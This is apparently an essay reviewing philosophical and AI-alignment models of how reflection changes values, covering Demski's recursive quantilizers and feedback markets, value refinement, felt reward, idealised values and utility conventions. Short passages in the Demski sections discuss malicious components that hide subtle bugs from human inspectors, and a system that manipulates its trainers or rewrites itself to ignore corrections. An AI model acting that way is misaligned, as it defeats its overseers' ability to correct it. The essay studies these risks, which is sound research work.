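This is hard to formalise because the hypotheses then include claims about how to evaluate hypotheses. Demski explains in the comments under *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that how far the system endorses a hypothesis can depend on how far it endorses that same hypothesis. An observation would shift the credences directly, and then again because the hypotheses used to evaluate others had gained or lost credence. He suspects that any such scheme has to violate Bayes' theorem. A commenter proposed a simpler design, in which the system keeps a log of its thoughts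 and one component reads the log, judges it and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter guessed that a couple of people working part-time could solve the problem in a few years. Demski agreed that it needn't be a multi-year obstacle. He thinks the difficulty comes from combining this demand with all the others, since the easy answers to each may be incompatible.

Even a complete theory would leave practical problems. People need tools to see what a system is thinking before they can comment on it. The system also has to be inclined from the start to interpret their comments sensibly. Finally, it may have to run a malicious program to assess it.

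### Recursive quantilizers

Demski worried that his list of demands would look impossible, so *Learning Normativity* ends with a design meant as a proof of concept. Its basic component is the quantilizer, a mild optimiser that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a "safe" distribution, meaning one from which a random draw is unlikely to be catastrophic. The quantilizer needs to be given the distribution, the fraction and a value function to score the options.

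Suppose the safe distribution consists of decisions that experienced museum trustees make, and 1 in 10,000 of these would be disastrous. A machine that always took the highest-scoring decision could choose a disaster every time if its value function was faulty. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 5% would choose a disaster at most 1 time in 500, even if the function ranked every disaster at the top. Designers who would accept that risk could therefore set the fraction at 5%.

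An ordinary quantilizer takes its three inputs as given. Demski wants the system to learn all three, using quantilizers to choose the inputs of other quantilizers.

1. Put an output, such as a plan, into a bundle with a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction.
2. Draw three bundles from a starting distribution. Take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the third.
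3. Quantilize with these inputs. The options are themselves bundles, so the result is a new bundle.
4. Produce many new bundles in this way, draw three of them, quantilize again and keep going.
5. Stop when a further round would leave the distribution of bundles unchanged. Draw one bundle from this "stationary distribution" and use its output.

A bundle from the tenth round depends on 3¹⁰ = 59,049 bundles from the starting distribution. At the stationary distribution, another level of learning to learn would make no difference, so Demski hopes to get the effect of infinitely many levels from one process.

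But there may be many stationary distributions, some useless or harmful. As a toy example, suppose every bundle is either careful or reckless, and quantilizing yields a careful bundle exactly when at least two of the three inputs are careful. The table shows the percentage of careful bundles for two starting distributions.

| Round | Starting with 60% careful | Starting with 40% careful |
|---|---|---|
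| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 72 | 28 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 97 | 3 |

The process moves towards only careful bundles in one case and only reckless bundles in the other. Both end points are stationary, so someone has to steer the system towards the right one. Demski does this by having the system learn about its starting distribution. When a person comments on a bundle, the system changes its credences about which starting distributions would eventually produce such a bundle.

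This lets people give many kinds of feedback. They can label a plan as bad, offer evidence about the value function, or supply records of human behaviour to test a proposed safe distribution. They can also comment on how the system scores value functions or safe distributions. If value functions can read the code of other bundles, people can teach the system to mark down suspicious code. The system needs an enormous amount of computation, because it has to build a large tree of quantilizers and run the tree many times to evaluate a single starting distribution.

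Demski thinks the design goes a long way towards removing the need for a perfect loss function and allowing learning at every level, but he calls its handling of reinterpretable feedback "a big failing". Someone has to decide how to translate each comment into a change in the system's credences. Like the trustee who can't undo her adviser's label, the system can't change that translation, even if it later learns that the person meant something else.

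He also doubts that feedback reaches the whole process. Malicious bundles in the starting distribution could select innocent-looking successors that contain subtle bugs, and then disappear. By the time people inspect the stationary distribution, they have nothing left to object to. They could delete the culprits from the starting distribution, but the system would learn nothing general from this because nothing above that distribution selected them. The only solution Demski sees is to assign credences directly to stationary distributions, but he doesn't know how to find these without running the code that might be malicious.

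Another commenter doubted that stationary distributions help much unless the system starts out benign in a strong sense, and the toy example supports that doubt. Demski largely agreed. He said that consistency isn't enough and should result from "sufficiently humanlike deliberation", which his design didn't encourage enough.

Another comment addressed the problem of reinterpretation. The commenter had tried treating feedback as a message from someone who chooses their words to be understood. In the word game Codenames, for example, a player who hears the clue "blue" can infer that her partner probably means "sky" and "sapphire", because for "sky" and "water" he would have said something like "weather". Demski acknowledged that his design completely lacked this idea. But he didn't want to build a particular theory of communication into the system, because the system might never get beyond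 it. He preferred to first work out how a system can learn at every level and then teach it about communication. The commenter accepted the criticism and conceded that there was essentially no theory of how a system could outgrow its initial model.

### Using traders to give feedback

Demski collects these posts in the sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, which includes a second post on recursive quantilizers, from December 2020. Two later posts in the sequence return to the markets of logical induction, where a hypothesis about what is right can be a trader.

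One of these introduces what Demski calls complete feedback, which means that the people training a system can add any trader they like to its market. This lets them influence every claim the system considers, including claims about what is valuable. They can also oppose a way of thinking they distrust by adding a trader that computes another trader's orders and places the opposite ones, cancelling its influence. This is feedback on a hypothesis, which was hard to provide in a useful form in a Bayesian system. With the reward button, people can control only the reward, so they can't rule out the theory that the button is what matters.

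A system that took all feedback at face value would still have an incentive to manipulate the people giving it. Demski wants people to train the system to distinguish legitimate feedback from feedback it obtained through manipulation. But if the system could decide for itself which feedback was legitimate, it might modify itself to ignore corrections it had wrongly classified as illegitimate. He leaves open whether a design can avoid both dangers and what the system would be guaranteed to learn. He regards complete feedback as necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

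One commenter asked to see the mathematics, and Demski agreed that the idea deserved a better write-up. Another objected that logical induction is about beliefs, whereas correcting an AI is about desires. This commenter argued that people who pushed the system's beliefs in a direction they liked would be working against the process that keeps those beliefs accurate. Demski answered that a logically uncertain variable can represent what an agent wants. He added that people's reactions to predictions can change the world, so even a system that only makes predictions has some responsibility for their effects. His reply shows that a market can contain estimates of value, but not what would make them accurate.

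In 2025 Demski addressed that question more directly by treating predictions and evidence as the same kind of thing, which he calls a judgement. When Alice buys a share and later sells it to Bob at a higher price, Bob's purchase is evidence that her prediction was right. Her own purchase was also evidence against the lower prices that came before. On this view, the theorem prover in a logical inductor is another trader, with unlimited money, that buys every proved sentence until its price reaches $1. Its unlimited money does no harm because it never reverses its bets, so it only transfers wealth from traders who bet against it to traders who bet the same way.

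Other traders can play a weaker version of the prover's role. A trader that favours simple claims might spend a limited amount of money to keep the prices of those claims from falling below 5 cents. Demski thinks philosophical intuitions work like this. They count against a theory, but other intuitions and better evidence can overturn them.

A market in the claim "returning the painting is right", with invented numbers and no prover, illustrates how this might help the trustee. One trader represents her tests and orders 0.3 − p shares at price p. A second represents her intuition that the family should have the painting, and orders 2 × (0.9 − p). The orders cancel when p = (0.3 + 1.8)/3 = 0.7. If other considerations outweigh her intuition in a series of similar cases, and the second trader's weight falls from 2 to 0.5, the price drops to (0.3 + 0.45)/1.5 = 0.5. The market has then discounted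 a whole type of feedback, which virtual evidence alone couldn't do.

With no prover, however, "loses out" means only that other fallible traders moved the price. A commenter raised this problem with Demski's suggestion that logical induction could be a model of philosophical reasoning. Without the proofs available in mathematics, the commenter argued, philosophical conclusions seem to rest only on the intuitions a person started with. People with different intuitions would reach different conclusions, even on questions that ought to have objective answers. The theorems of logical induction don't remove this worry, because the ones that guarantee correct prices rely on the prover. Demski's account explains how fallible judgements could correct one another, but it doesn't guarantee that the result would be right.

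### Values without a ground truth

Demski's agenda keeps much of the model of value uncertainty as logical uncertainty. Reflection can still change an agent's estimates of value, but the agent should not expect them to rise or fall on average. Logical induction remains his best example of a system that learns how to reason rather than just following one fixed rule for revising its beliefs.

The agenda differs from the model on what the agent is estimating. In the model, the trustee's standard fixes the value of returning the painting before she works it out. *Learning Normativity* starts from the observation that norms result from complex negotiation between people, so they need not come from maximising any set of values. The rules of English, for example, took shape without anyone calculating what correct English was. If norms in general are like this, there may be no finished formula whose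 output the agent is estimating.

Demski (2020) goes further in *Normativity*, arguing that in the normative sense "there is no ground truth for human values". He grants that there are facts about people's brains, including which arguments they accept and what they would do in various situations. But in his view, values in the normative sense are subject only to a process of revision, which can revise any particular value and also the standard for what makes a revision legitimate. He therefore objects to defining someone's values as what she would conclude after thinking for a very long time, since she might go mad or her values might drift. He would prefer to give a system several such definitions, point out the flaws in each, comment on how the system reasons about the flaws, and let it generalise.

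On this view, the trustee's five tests are evidence about what is right, not a definition of it, so her colleague's objection can lower her confidence in the tests. This describes many real changes of mind better than the fixed standard does, but it gives up the guarantee of converging to a value that the axioms settle. There is no proof that an agent which keeps revising its standard will converge to the right one. The reviewers note that self-examining processes may not all reach the same conclusions about norms, and that much would depend on where each started.

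A commenter called Bunthut saw a tension in Demski's position, because any formal system has some fixed assumptions and so can't revise everything. A system that could revise anything would be limited only by what is physically possible, and it is hard to see how rationality could constrain it. Demski compared his aim to a programmable computer, whose hardware is fixed but imposes very few limits on the programs it runs. He wants a learning system that assumes more than a bare computer does, but less than a standard Bayesian predictor, which can learn many theories but can never learn to stop using Bayes' theorem.

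This answer gives logical uncertainty a role again. If the learning system has fixed rules, what it will conclude from given feedback is the output of a program, and an agent can be logically uncertain about that output. But Demski doesn't identify the right answer with that output. If he did, an agent that could influence the feedback could change what was right, as in riggable learning. So logical uncertainty can still model an agent's doubt about what it will conclude. On Demski's view, the agent can also doubt whether it should accept that conclusion, and no calculation from its present rules can conclusively settle that question.

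Another commenter, romeostevensit, saw no need for an infinite hierarchy, since human brains are finite. He compared a person's values, beliefs and goals to the planks of a ship that sailors repair at sea, holding some in place while they replace others. Demski did not object to circular justification, but he thought that theories built on it usually treat one notion of coherence as fixed, when it should also be open to revision. He also thought the analogy offers no way to improve the ship except to continue the repairs for longer, which could make it worse. Asking what makes a repair good adds a level to the hierarchy, and he argued that people have to ask this to tell helpful reflection from harmful drift.

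## Other models of how reflection changes values

So far, reflection has changed only what the trustee thinks her options are worth, but it can also change the options themselves. The museum could return the painting by handing it over in a lawyer's office, or by transferring ownership at a public ceremony and keeping the painting on display as a loan from the family. She may value these outcomes very differently without having noticed, because she thinks of both as "returning the painting".

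*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models reflection as noticing differences of this kind. In what London and Mohseni call value refinement, an agent draws finer distinctions among her options and evaluates each one.

### The value of splitting an act

London and Mohseni use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which an agent can always make a proposition more specific. The agent starts with a short list of acts and refines one of them by dividing it into two versions that she hadn't told apart. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will then give the two versions, and let q be the probability that she would carry out the undivided act in the first way. She doesn't know these numbers in advance, but she has probabilities for what they might turn out to be. The refinement reflection principle requires her present value for the act, U(A), to satisfy

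U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

where E stands for her present expectation. This is the condition of no expected net update, applied to finer distinctions.

Suppose returning the painting is worth 0.5 and the only alternative, leaving it in storage, is worth 0.4. If the trustee tells the museum's lawyers to return it, they are equally likely to do so publicly or privately. On reflection, she finds that a public return is worth 0.8 and a private one 0.2. The average is still 0.5, but she can now ask for the public return and get 0.8, a gain of 0.3.

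She can reflect before choosing a version instead of guessing which one she will prefer. Suppose she thinks reflection is equally likely to give 0.8 to the private return and 0.2 to the public one, or the reverse. Each version is then worth 0.5 to her now, so she has no reason to ask for one over the other. If she reflects first, she can expect 0.8, because she will pick whichever version turns out better.

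London and Mohseni prove that refining the best act on the list has strictly positive expected value if the reflection principle holds, neither version of the act has a probability of zero, and the two versions might differ in value. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any average that gives weight to both. Good's theorem guarantees only that free evidence does not lower expected value.

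The guarantee doesn't cover acts lower on the list. If the reading scheme were still available at 0.6, splitting the return of the painting into 0.8 and 0.2 would gain the trustee only 0.2. Splitting it into 0.55 and 0.45 would gain her nothing, because she would fund the scheme anyway.

London and Mohseni describe their third condition as a chance that the act's overall value will change, but the proof requires a chance that the versions will differ in value. Suppose reflection would put both versions at 0.8 or both at 0.2, with equal probability, and storage were worth 0.1. The overall value would certainly change, but the trustee would return the painting in either case and so gain nothing from reflecting.

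Refinement also takes time. London and Mohseni give a stopping rule for cases where each refinement involves the same loss, c, and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero. The agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least c. If the gains are 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and so on, and c is 0.04, the trustee should refine twice, for a net gain of 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. If c is above 0.12, she shouldn't start. The rule can fail when distinctions are useful only in combination, just as ten minutes' thought didn't help her unless she continued for longer. The assumption of shrinking gains excludes such cases.

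### Conflicts between values

Refinement can also help an agent who doesn't know how to weigh one value against another. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that such an agent should consider every possible weighting and rule out any option that isn't best under at least one of them. This may leave her with several options and no way to choose. London and Mohseni suggest that she look for a better version of one of those options instead.

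Suppose the trustee cares about justice and about public access to art, but can't say how much of one is worth how much of the other. The museum can keep the painting on display or return it.

| Option | Justice | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Return it, in whichever way the lawyers choose | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Return it publicly and borrow it back | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Return it privately | 0.85 | 0.10 |

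In the first two rows, each option is better on one value and worse on the other. Once she separates the two ways of returning the painting, the public return is best on both values, so she can choose it without deciding how to weight them.

London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of revealing such an option if the agent gives some probability to a range of outcomes in which one exists. This condition is so close to the conclusion that the theorem adds little. The example is more useful because it shows that an agent may not need to resolve every doubt about her values to choose well.

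### Refinement and the learning of facts

London and Mohseni argue that value refinement can't be reduced to learning facts. This is hard to establish in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which treats both acts and facts as propositions. The trustee could also split "return the painting" according to whether the family's claim is rightful. The two versions would be worth 1 and 0, which again average 0.5. But she can't choose the version worth 1, because she doesn't control whether the claim is rightful. The theorem assumes that both versions are among the agent's available acts, so it applies only if she controls which one comes about.

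Refinement therefore gives an agent new options, whereas a fact such as the contents of the letter helps her choose among the options she already has. This difference doesn't show that she gained the new options by some means other than learning facts. A driver who finds a short cut on a map also gains a new option by learning a fact about roads.

London and Mohseni argue from games, where new information can leave a player worse off because the other players respond to it. If value refinement helps even there, they reason, it must do something that information doesn't. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each thinks that whatever one gains the other loses. The two then notice that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange to the benefit of both.

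Their theorem covers games with two players who have two options each and whose payoffs always add up to zero. When one player splits an option into two versions, the expected total payoff rises above zero in the equilibrium that is best for the players jointly. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If both players prefer the same version, the other version drops out of play and both benefit. If they disagree, the total averages zero or more.

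The theorem doesn't apply if the players know that the game will stay zero-sum, as chess does. The paper's introduction claims that refinement makes such games positive-sum "with moral certainty", but the theorem proves less than that. The proof also assumes that changes good for one player don't tend to be bad for the other, whereas the theorem as stated excludes only perfect opposition.

Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't show that refinement differs from gaining information. The theorem concerns the players' combined payoff, so it doesn't guarantee that the player who refines will gain, just as information can harm the player who receives it. Learning facts can also raise the combined payoff. If the arborist had learnt from the baker's recipe book that she uses only the rind, they would have divided the orange in the same way.

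A companion theorem about bargaining has a gap in its proof. When two people discover that a good has two parts that they value differently, each can take more of the part she prefers. If the arborist cares only about the seeds and the baker only about the rind, both go from getting half of what they want to getting all of it. London and Mohseni conclude that under John Nash's rule for fair bargains, both sides gain on average from this kind of refinement. Their proof assumes that nobody's payoff under the rule can fall when more agreements become possible, which is false in general. Suppose two people can each get up to 1, whatever the other gets, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's rule gives them 1 each. If an agreement worth 10 to the first and 0 to the second becomes possible, along with mixtures of it and the old ones, the rule gives them 5 and about 0.56, so the second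 person's payoff falls. The theorem may still be true of the symmetric cases it covers, but it needs a different proof.

A better reason to distinguish refinement from learning facts about the world is that, as London and Mohseni write, the changes they describe occur because an agent can specify more precisely the commitments she already endorses. The trustee may have already known everything about public and private returns, and only now have worked out what her commitment to justice implies about each. But the logical model also describes reflection this way, as working out implications without observing anything new.

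### Could a logically uncertain agent refine its values?

An agent that treats utility as a logically uncertain variable can estimate the utility of each version of an act separately, provided its language can already express both versions. Listing further versions and estimating their utilities is computation, so the trustee's gain of 0.3 is an ordinary value of computation. For a logical inductor, the theorem on no expected net update corresponds to the refinement reflection principle, but it holds only in the long run.

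Neither model explains which distinctions are worth looking for. London and Mohseni assume that the agent has probabilities for the results of splits it hasn't yet thought of, but they don't say where a real agent would get them.

New concepts seem to pose a harder problem. Someone who has only asked which of two parties owns the painting might start to ask whether anyone can own such a thing. London and Mohseni compare their model with Richard Bradley's theory of growing awareness, which distinguishes between dividing the possibilities an agent already recognises and adding possibilities outside them. Their model extends only Bradley's account of dividing possibilities. It assumes a complete set of propositions that contains every finer description from the start. Reflection brings more of that set to the agent's attention.

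Logical uncertainty can partly account for how an agent invents new concepts. The language of arithmetic can define any concept that a program can test for, so inventing such a concept means using computation to pick out a useful formula that was already available. However, a definition doesn't determine how much the concept matters. The agent can work that out if its axioms connect the concept to utility. Otherwise, more computation won't help, and the agent would need something else to settle the question, such as feedback, a feeling or a decision.

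### Felt reward as evidence

Many philosophers follow David Hume in holding that facts about how the world is don't entail how it ought to be. If they are right, it is hard to see how any observation could teach someone what to value. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought Gap* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) proposes that felt reward can do this because it is evidence about a person's values.

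Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trustee once returned a drawing to another family and felt deeply satisfied. She thinks such a feeling has a probability of 0.8 if she values restitution for its own sake and 0.3 if she doesn't. Her credence that she values it starts at 0.5, and the feeling raises it to 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. She then remembers the champagne and applause, which would have made her feel just as good either way. The feeling no longer favours one hypothesis over the other, so her credence returns to 0.5.

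Treating reward as evidence is much more plausible than treating it as the thing a person values. Someone who knows that a drug produces pleasure by acting directly on her brain doesn't have to conclude that she values taking it. The view also accounts for much armchair reflection, since imagined cases produce feelings too. A person who is horrified by an imagined consequence of her principle has made an observation about her values.

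One objection is that the feeling supports a conclusion about values only because of the assumed figures of 0.8 and 0.3. The trustee can't check these figures directly, because she never observes her values apart from such evidence. Someone who thought that satisfaction mostly tracks social approval would draw a different conclusion from the same feeling. The step from "is" to "ought" therefore depends on an assumed link between feelings and values that didn't come from observation. A defender can reply that perception has a similar problem, since people can check their eyes only by looking again or using their other senses. Feelings, choices and considered judgements can likewise correct one another to some extent.

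The objection that rewards may change a person's values as well as reveal them is harder to answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard it as the highest good, because it gives their brains strong reward signals of the same kind as those from travel or love. He asks whether they have discovered something about what is good for them or acquired an addiction that they endorse. Knowing the cause of the feeling doesn't settle this, because every pleasure has some cause in the brain. As with definitions of idealised values, someone still has to say which causes count as distortions.

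### Values made by reflection

The bliss machine comes from Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, which examines attempts to define a person's values by appeal to an idealised version of her. He describes the hope behind these attempts as the hope that each person is already running a "figure out my values computation", and that uncertainty about values is logical uncertainty about its output. He doubts that most people are running one.

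Idealising a person's values usually starts with giving them all the relevant information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This version can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, who could create a world of happy puppies instead. By assumption, the present Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but that doesn't tell him whether the process would improve his judgement or replace his values.

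Someone who uses reflection to decide what to value needs to know which procedure for reflecting is right. If their present attitudes determine the right procedure, they can't be wrong about it, and those attitudes may conflict. If their idealised attitudes determine it, the definition is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. They could require the procedure to produce someone who approves of it, but successful brainwashing would also pass that test.

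Carlsmith also worries about path dependence, where the order in which someone meets experiences and arguments affects where she ends up, even if she eventually meets all of them. Suppose a woman holds a principle with firmness 5 and will consider two cases that count against it. Her judgements about the cases have firmness 4 and 6. When the principle conflicts with a judgement, she gives up whichever she holds less firmly, and if the principle survives, its firmness rises by 2. She keeps the principle if she considers the weaker judgement first, because its firmness has risen to 7 by the time she considers the other, but she gives it up if she considers the stronger judgement first.

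If she considers the weaker case first, she keeps the principle and it rises to 7, so she also keeps it after considering the stronger case. If she considers the stronger case first, she gives up the principle. She starts with the same views and considers the same cases either way.

A defender of a fixed standard can call this bad reasoning, since surviving a weak objection shouldn't protect a principle from a strong one. A logical inductor avoids this problem in the long run for questions its axioms settle. But that defence assumes that the woman's values settle the matter. Carlsmith suggests that even a person's choice of procedure for settling such matters might depend on the weather or on what he had for breakfast.

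Carlsmith thinks some choices would be mistakes for him even if his possible idealised selves disagreed about much else. Devoting himself to eating bricks would be one, because he thinks it unlikely that many of those selves would do it. The logical model could therefore apply to the questions on which the reasonable procedures agree, and leave the other questions without a definite answer.

However, he thinks that a person could reject an idealised self even if every procedure led to it. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to accept that self's authority. In his view, some choices create a person's values rather than conform to an existing standard, and people have to make such choices throughout their reflection, not just at the end. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice could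 avoid being arbitrary.

One commenter on the essay proposed idealising in small steps. People would first remove the most obvious obstacles to thinking well, and each improved version of them would choose the next improvement. He or she conceded that even these steps would involve value judgements. Another commenter considered the argument that people should bet on the idealisation procedures agreeing, because if the procedures disagree, every outcome is equally good and nobody loses by deferring to one of them. He replied that this suits people whose values are still unformed, but that someone with firm convictions could lose what she cares about by deferring to a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary.

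### Weighing past and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), values can simply change, and the question is which ones should guide a choice when they do. In one example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values making her own decisions, so police work would frustrate her now. But she knows that if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

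Pettigrew recommends that a person make decisions using their present credences and a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Pettigrew's later blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes a person as "a corporate entity, a collective" of selves with different values.

In a simplified version of Aneri's choice, let conservation be worth 0.7 to her present self. If she chose it, her values wouldn't change, so it would also be worth 0.7 later. Let police work be worth 0.3 to her present self and 0.75 to the officer she would become. If her present self has a weight of w and the later self has the rest, police work is worth

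0.3w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 − 0.45w

This is greater than 0.7 only if w is below 1/9. She should choose conservation unless her present values count for very little.

Pettigrew defends averaging with an argument about distance. If a combined utility function isn't a weighted average of the selves' functions, some weighted average is closer to each of them, so no self has a reason to prefer the original function. The argument doesn't determine the weights, and the second half of the book is about how to set them.

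The book also rejects the idea that one true utility function lies behind a person's changing values. The logical model assumes only that one standard lies behind a single agent's changing *estimates*. That assumption may hold for the trustee's five tests but not for Aneri's career, because neither Aneri nor the officer she would become has made an error that further calculation would correct.

### Comparing utilities by convention

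Averaging across selves requires a common scale, just as the shopper needed one to average across candidate utility functions. If Aneri doubled all of her later self's utilities, police work would be worth 1.5 to that self. Assuming her values stay the same if she chooses conservation, she should then choose police work for any w below 2/3.

Narens and Skyrms (2020), in *The pursuit of happiness*, look at the same problem between people. They argue that groups can make meaningful comparisons of utility by forming conventions. The related paper *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others* shows that when people keep adjusting to one another, a large class of adjustment processes leads them to agree on how to compare differences in utility, although no correct comparison existed beforehand.

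As a toy example, suppose Adam thinks one unit of his utility should count for as much as four of Eve's, and Eve thinks it should count for as much as one of hers. If they move towards each other at the same speed, they will meet at 2.5. If Eve moves three times as fast as Adam, they will meet at 3.25. Either number would serve as a convention, and Adam and Eve might both come to regard it as an objective truth.

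This weakens a natural argument for a fixed standard. If several careful people reflect together and come to agree, they may have found an answer that already existed, or they may only have accommodated one another. The model concerns comparisons between people, so applying it to one person's values is an analogy. It suits a group negotiating a code of ethics better than someone thinking alone.

### One change of mind

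Carlsmith's essay mentions Cindy, who thinks people should raise average wellbeing but would switch to raising total wellbeing if she learnt more about what the average view implies. A standard kind of thought experiment could change her mind. It starts with 1,000 people whose lives are pure torment, each with a wellbeing of −10. Adding another 1,000 people at −8 raises the average to −9, so Cindy's principle favours creating them, even though the total falls from −10,000 to −18,000. Cindy is appalled and gives up the principle.

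| Account | What is fixed | What moves Cindy | Must two careful reasoners with the same start agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | A standard that determines her values | Working out what the standard implies | In the limit, if the standard settles the question |
| Value refinement | Her existing commitments and a complete set of finer descriptions | Noticing a difference between two ways of raising the average | No theorem requires it |
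| Felt reward | Her underlying values and their assumed link to feelings | Her horror at the imagined case | Only if their feelings and assumptions match |
| Values as choices | Facts about what she would conclude by each route | Her decision to trust the case over the principle | No |
| Weighted selves | Each self's utilities and the weights | The replacement of one self's values by another's | On what to do, if they use the same utilities and weights |
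| Convention | Each person's own preferences | Adjustment to other people | Perhaps within a group, but not between groups |

The logical model can't treat the average principle as Cindy's whole standard. If it were, the calculation would show that she should create the miserable people. Anyone using the model has to say that her real standard was something deeper, perhaps a way of balancing principles against judgements about cases, and that the principle was a mistaken guess about what that standard implied. This explanation fits someone who adopted the principle because it seemed to match her judgements, but it is less convincing for someone who had accepted all its consequences for years and then stopped.

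Refinement explains why Cindy can keep much of what attracted her to the principle. She had valued "raising the average" at, say, 0.5, without separating improving people's lives from adding bad lives that are slightly better than the others. She now values improving lives at 0.8 and adding bad lives at 0.2. But the model doesn't explain why she values adding bad lives at 0.2. A supporter of the reward account could say this value came from her horror, and a supporter of the logical model could say her other commitments implied it. If neither explanation is right, she may have chosen the value.

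Suppose Cindy has a twin who started with the same views, considered the same cases in a different order and kept the principle. On the logical model, either at least one of them hasn't finished reasoning or their shared standard doesn't settle the question. On Carlsmith's view, both may have finished reasoning without either being mistaken. The disagreement alone doesn't show which account is right.

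The twins could exchange notes. If they still disagreed after each had examined how the other reached their view, it would be less likely that a shared standard settles the question. If they came to agree, they might have found what their standard implies, or they might have formed a convention. A better test would use many pairs, isolated from one another. If every pair reached the same view, that would be evidence of a common answer. If the twins agreed within each pair but the pairs disagreed, convention would be the better explanation.
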